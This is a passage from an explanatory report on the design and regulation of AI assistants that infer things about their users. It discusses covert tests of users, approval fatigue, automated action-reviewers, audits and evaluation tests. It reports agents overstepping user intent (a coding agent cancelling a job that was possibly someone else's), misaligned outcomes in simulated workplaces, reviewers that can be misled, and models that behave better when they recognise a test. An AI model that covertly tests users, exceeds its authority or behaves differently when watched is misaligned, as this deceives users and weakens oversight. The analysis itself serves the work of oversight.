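Contacts have rights under the GDPR as well. The law exempts a user who keeps notes on her friends for private purposes, but not a company that provides the means of processing them. Such a company must normally tell people when it has obtained their data from somebody else, unless doing so would take disproportionate effort. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, written for the UK regulator, Malcolm (2026) accepts that agents bring real benefits for low-risk tasks such as booking a restaurant, but says they raise new questions about how the law applies. The regulator plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

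Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has gone furthest on training. On 4 December 2026, it announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model* (2026) that several unnamed companies had planned to train models on private messages extracted by their agents or similar tools, and had now committed not to. The regulator considers such training a serious intrusion on users and non-users and says that it breaches the GDPR. A few weeks earlier, the platform X had suspended training on third-party data from its agent Grok Bot at the regulator's request, as UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* reported from Politico Europe. The commissioner Dale Sunderland said that the operation of agents was not itself the problem. These steps therefore limit what companies may do with a contact's messages once an agent has extracted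 them, but leave open whether an agent may build a page about him.

### Manipulation and emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, restricts some uses of what a system has inferred. It bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Under similar conditions, it also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

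A note that someone responds to short messages after ten at night doesn't meet that test, but a system that used such notes to sell loans to people it had identified as desperate might meet it. The difficult cases are in between, where each nudge does too little harm to count but the total harm could be large. A user would also find it hard to prove that a message changed her decision, since she can't know what she would have done without it.

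The ban on emotion recognition applies only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, and only to systems that use biometric data such as a face or a voice. For example, an employer may not use software to detect stress in an employee's voice. The ban doesn't apply if an assistant infers the same stress from the wording of her emails, although the GDPR still applies.

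The data protection rules may change. In early December, Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported that the Council of the European Union, which represents member states' governments, had agreed on its position on proposals to simplify them.

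## Setting limits on a system that models its users

Whatever the law ends up requiring, the people who build and review an assistant will still have to decide which hypotheses the system may hold, how it may test them, what it may do while it is unsure, how users can correct it, and what records it keeps for outsiders.

### Decide which hypotheses the system may hold

A designer can limit the assistant to hypotheses that affect at least one decision it has to make. The calendar assistant has three explanations for the declined meetings: F (the user wants her mornings free, 0.55), C (she avoids a colleague, 0.39) and M (she has a medical appointment, 0.06). Blocking out her mornings would cause the same loss under C and M, so the assistant could merge them into "some other reason", with a probability of 0.45. Neither its best plan nor the value of asking about her mornings would change, but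 it would no longer hold a claim about her health or her relationship with a colleague.

The merger makes the assistant somewhat less helpful. An afternoon meeting would probably suit someone with morning appointments, but not someone who is avoiding the other person, and the assistant could no longer distinguish these cases. A designer who wants it to suggest better times could add the hypothesis "an afternoon meeting would suit her", which leaves out the user's reasons.

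The rules for forming a hypothesis about a user can differ from the rules for keeping or sharing it. Monteiro and colleagues found that people's wishes differ between these stages. An assistant might use a hypothesis for the current task, delete it afterwards and never share it.

Telling a language model to avoid sensitive subjects is a weak way to enforce these limits. Monteiro and colleagues cite research in which models failed to judge on their own whether a flow of information suited its setting, but did better when they had to reason explicitly about factors such as who would receive it. Restricting access is more reliable. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that a privacy instruction doesn't limit what an agent can reach. If the assistant shouldn't form hypotheses about health, it is safer to keep hospital letters away from it,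 although it then can't help with hospital appointments.

### Use the least intrusive test that will do

To test a hypothesis, the assistant should first look at data it already has for the job, then ask an open question, and then propose a trial that the user knows about. A covert test comes last, if it is ever justified. Each step imposes more on the user than the one before, so the assistant should go further only if a remaining doubt could affect its decision.

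The table compares these options for the calendar assistant, assuming a ten-week plan for the user's mornings with the gain of 10 or loss of 5 spread evenly over the weeks. Blocking her mornings immediately is worth 3.23.

| Means | What it costs her | Expected value before that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check how she answered an old morning invitation from someone else | A private conclusion that she doesn't see | 3.98 |
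| Ask "Shall I keep your mornings free?" | A moment's attention | 3.85 |
| Keep her mornings free for a week with her agreement, then ask whether to continue | A week of a plan that may not suit her | 5.26 |
| Secretly test her with an afternoon meeting | A booking she may have to decline, made for a reason she doesn't know | 4.46 |

For the first row, we assume that she would have declined the old invitation with probability 0.8 under F, 0.1 under C and 0.7 under M. Checking whether she declined it takes none of her time and is worth slightly more than asking her. But if she accepted it, the system raises its probability that she avoids her colleague from 0.39 to 0.73, and she never sees this happen. The system should therefore check existing data first only when testing hypotheses that the designer has already allowed.

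The disclosed trial has the highest value because she finds out what the plan is like before she judges it. The trial week is worth 0.32 on average. If she then keeps the plan only when it suits her, the other nine weeks are worth 4.94. This assumes she answers accurately at the end. Since people often leave defaults alone, the trial should stop by itself unless she renews it. This keeps her from being stuck with a plan she never chose, though she might lose one she liked.

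### Penalise covert tests or forbid them

A designer can make the assistant prefer the open question to the covert test by subtracting a penalty whenever it tests someone without telling them. The penalty has to be above about 0.61, the difference between the test's value of 4.46 and the question's value of 3.85. If interrupting the user with a question does 0.2 units of harm, the penalty has to be above 0.81.

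Even then, the assistant might run the test when it can't ask. If she has switched off questions, it will choose the test over blocking her mornings immediately unless the penalty is at least about 1.24. A fixed penalty also becomes less effective as the stakes rise. If every gain and loss were ten times larger, the test would beat the question by 6.1, so a penalty of 1 would not change the assistant's choice. An assistant with a fixed penalty would therefore be most willing to test people secretly about the matters that affect them most.

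The system shouldn't set its own penalty or estimate it from how its user reacts, because it could then influence the estimate, which is the problem uninfluenceable learning is meant to prevent. The operator is also a poor choice, because it may profit from what the tests reveal. The user should be able to raise the penalty as far as she likes. But she can't agree to a test on behalf of her colleague, who receives the invitation too, so there should be a minimum that neither she nor the operator can lower. The developer could set this minimum, subject to outside review, or a regulator could.

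For an assistant that schedules meetings, a ban on covert tests is simpler and loses little, since a disclosed trial is more useful. Secrecy is easier to justify when other people's safety depends on the result, as with the distracted driver, though even there a warning might do more good.

### Decide when to act, ask or wait

Designers often forget the option of waiting. Suppose that within a week someone will invite the calendar user to a morning meeting without the assistant's involvement. Her answer will be as informative as the old invitation would have been, but nine weeks of the plan will remain instead of ten. Waiting is therefore worth 3.58, compared with 3.23 for acting now and 3.85 for asking. If a question does more than 0.27 units of harm, the assistant should wait.

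These values depend on the assistant's probabilities, so the designer also needs rules that hold when the assistant guesses wrong. The assistant can act if the user can easily undo the result, nobody else is affected, and it tells her what it assumed. It should ask before doing anything that is hard to reverse, makes a commitment to someone else on her behalf, or spends her money. It should wait if it will soon learn the answer without asking and the delay does little harm.

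A person who agrees to a goal hasn't agreed to every way of reaching it. A user who says "clear my morning" may not want her assistant to cancel a meeting of ten people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to cancel "my job". The agent found the running job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic built an automated check that treats whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

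That rule is sensible but hard to apply. The check let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said, or an earlier approval, as consent to the action. Deciding what someone has agreed to requires inferring what they want, so a second model can make the same mistake as the first.

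### OpenAI's dots

OpenAI combined several of these limits in its dots, launched on 29 September 2026. A dot is an always-on agent that runs on the model GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. It also looks for useful work that nobody has requested. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots* describes an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved it.

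OpenAI calls this unprompted work proactive research. During it, a dot can read permitted sources and save private notes, according to the company's help page, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Its research tools can't directly message other people, change content through plugins or control a browser or computer.

For other work, users can write Custom Rules that set what a dot may do alone, what needs their approval and what it may not do at all. They can't use these rules to lift the limits on proactive research. Before a dot does anything that could affect a user's accounts or share information, a separate check compares the action with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Users always have to do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

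The read-only limit on background research would prevent a dot from secretly booking the afternoon meeting, because that would change the calendar. The limit is strong because it restricts the dot's tools rather than relying on the model's judgement. But it doesn't stop a dot from drawing private conclusions and writing them down. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a dot can also send its user questions and updates. In principle, it could learn about her by varying its suggestions and watching how she responds, without changing anything in an app.

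OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces under the default approval policy. OpenAI classified 3% of the outcomes as misaligned, compared with 8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The company deliberately made these tests difficult, so the figures don't predict how often a dot will overstep in ordinary use.

### When people approve everything

Approval rules work only if people read what they approve. Meta's executives told Axios that frequent requests can lead people to approve them by reflex, which undermines safety. Meta designed Muse to carry on without asking when the user has already authorised a lower-risk task.

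According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they exercise judgement when they have something substantial to consider.

Anthropic then ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

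| Who reviewed the command | Share of dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| Testers | 13.6% |
| Testers, early in a session | about 17% |
| Testers, after 50 or more requests | about 5% |
| Automated check | 89% |

The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers stopped only 6 that the check allowed, so requiring commands to pass both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

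This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous requests, and the decline over a session fits fatigue. However, Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But it didn't assign users to these groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

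Reflexive approval also makes a system worse at learning what people want. If users approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that they wanted the action by only about 1.12, a rough figure because the two percentages come from different groups. A refusal is much stronger evidence, multiplying the odds that they didn't want it by about 4.5. An assistant that treats every approval as a sincere preference will infer that its user is happy with almost anything.

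A separate check can reduce the number of requests for a user's approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A separate agent decides whether to allow an action, because the agent doing the work is under pressure to treat the need for approval as an obstacle. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval. The reviewing agent allowed 713 and refused 7. After those refusals, the working agent found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

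A person who gets three interruptions instead of 720 has a realistic chance of reading each one. But the reviewer can be wrong, and Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They add that it isn't designed to catch a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI may also use a different check in dots. The calendar assistant could reasonably let such a check handle routine bookings and ask the user only about invitations to new people, cancellations and anything that reveals a private matter.

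### Let people see and correct the user model

Stored profiles are the easiest part of a user model to show people. Monteiro and colleagues cite studies of the pages where Google and Facebook showed users the advertising interests they had inferred. These inferences often surprised people, and some used the pages to change them. The tool Monteiro and colleagues built for ChatGPT histories goes further by separating the facts it extracts from the conclusions it draws from them. This is useful because facts and conclusions need different corrections. If the calendar assistant has recorded a refusal that never happened, the user should fix the record. If the refusal happened but the explanation is wrong, she should be able to reject the explanation and keep the meeting history.

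A language model can also infer things about its user that are not in any stored profile. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) read a user's apparent age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal activity of an open-source chatbot. They displayed these guesses on a dashboard beside the conversation, updated them in real time and let users change them, which also changed how the chatbot behaved. Participants appreciated seeing the guesses, and the dashboard helped them uncover biased behaviour and feel more in control.

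The study shows that deleting a profile may not stop a chatbot from tailoring its answers to what it infers about the user. But the study's dashboard could display only the four attributes the researchers had chosen in advance. To find out whether a model had inferred that someone was avoiding a colleague, a designer would first have to build a way to detect that inference. The reading could also be wrong about what the model had inferred, even if it was right about the user.

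Users have much less control over what dots remember than over ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they can review, change or delete. At launch, users of dots could neither view nor edit individual memories. When OpenAI later extended dots to Plus subscribers, users still couldn't delete memories one at a time. Disconnecting an app stops a dot from reading anything new there, but the dot keeps what it has already saved. Removing one false belief therefore requires resetting the whole dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks, so many people will presumably leave the false belief in place.

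A profile that users can read takes time to check, and anyone who can open the user's account can read it too, including a partner or an employer. The designer could show only the claims that affected a recent decision and require a password for sensitive ones. If the assistant moves a meeting because of a guess, it could show the guess beside the new time, where the user is most likely to notice a mistake.

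### Keep records that an outsider can check

Users can spot a false claim about themselves, but they can't easily tell whether a system is testing them or treating them differently from other people. To check for this, an outside auditor needs a record of each significant decision, with the hypotheses and their probabilities, the evidence, the alternatives and the action taken. Suppose the record shows that the calendar assistant blocked the user's mornings even though it rated blocking them at 3.23 and asking her at 3.85. The auditor can then find out whether there was a good reason not to ask. With the original inputs, the auditor can also rerun the decision without the reward for information, to check whether the assistant blocked her mornings to test her.

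The record should rely on what the system did, because the system's explanation may be a rationalisation. Similarly, Anthropic's automated check doesn't see the agent's messages, so the agent's arguments can't lead it to approve an action.

Detailed records create a second copy of the user's private information. The system could encrypt the wording of each hypothesis with a key that the user holds, and leave its category, probability and date readable. An auditor could then count how often the system formed hypotheses about health, but would need users' permission to read them. When a user deletes a claim, the system should also delete the encrypted wording from the record.

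Companies already do parts of this for other purposes. OpenAI keeps activity logs that help its security teams explain what its coding agents did. In November 2026 it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. To evaluate user models in a similar way, outside evaluators would need access to the profiles, or at least to a sample from users who had agreed.

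### Four tests for a reviewer

To test the system's calibration, the reviewer collects claims it made with a stated confidence and checks how many are true. Of 200 claims made with 0.8 confidence, about 160 should be true, though chance alone would usually put the total between 149 and 171. But an overall figure can hide serious errors. Suppose 10 of the 200 claims concern health and only 3 of those are true, while 157 of the other 190 are true. The total is 160, so the system passes even though most of its health claims are false. The reviewer should check sensitive categories separately. The test also misses guesses that influence the system's behaviour but never appear as claims, and it depends on people judging claims about themselves accurately.

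A reviewer can test how a system infers preferences by setting up accounts whose preferences are known in advance. In one, the user might accept afternoon meetings and decline morning ones, whoever sends the invitation. The reviewer then checks whether the system identifies the preference, how much evidence it needs and whether it covertly tests the user. Other accounts should have no consistent preference, so the reviewer can see whether the system invents one. Even if the system succeeds in 20 out of 20 accounts, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%. Real users are less consistent than invented ones because they change their minds and share accounts. A system that recognises the test might behave better than usual, and the reviewer learns little from one preference about what else the system has inferred.

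A reviewer can test how the user model affects the system's behaviour by sending the same requests with the user's profile, with no profile and with somebody else's. The reviewer repeats each version several times because replies vary by chance. This can reveal whether the system changes its advice, the prices it shows or how often it urges the user to act. The profiles should include people who are lonely, in debt or easily persuaded, since Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to behave harmfully with only 2% of its users. The reviewer has to judge whether any difference is good or bad. The test misses influence that builds up over months, as well as guesses that the model makes from the current conversation, which remain when the profile is removed.

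To test whether a system has deleted a fact about a user, the reviewer creates two accounts that are identical except that one contains an extra fact, such as a planned move to another city. The reviewer deletes that fact, waits long enough for any background updates to run, and gives both accounts the same tasks. If only the account that had the fact still gets suggestions about moving, the deletion has failed. If the accounts behave alike, the company may still hold a copy that this system no longer uses, or may have used the fact to train a later model. The test would also miss copies held by other people's assistants. To look for the company's own copies, the reviewer needs access to its storage and training records.
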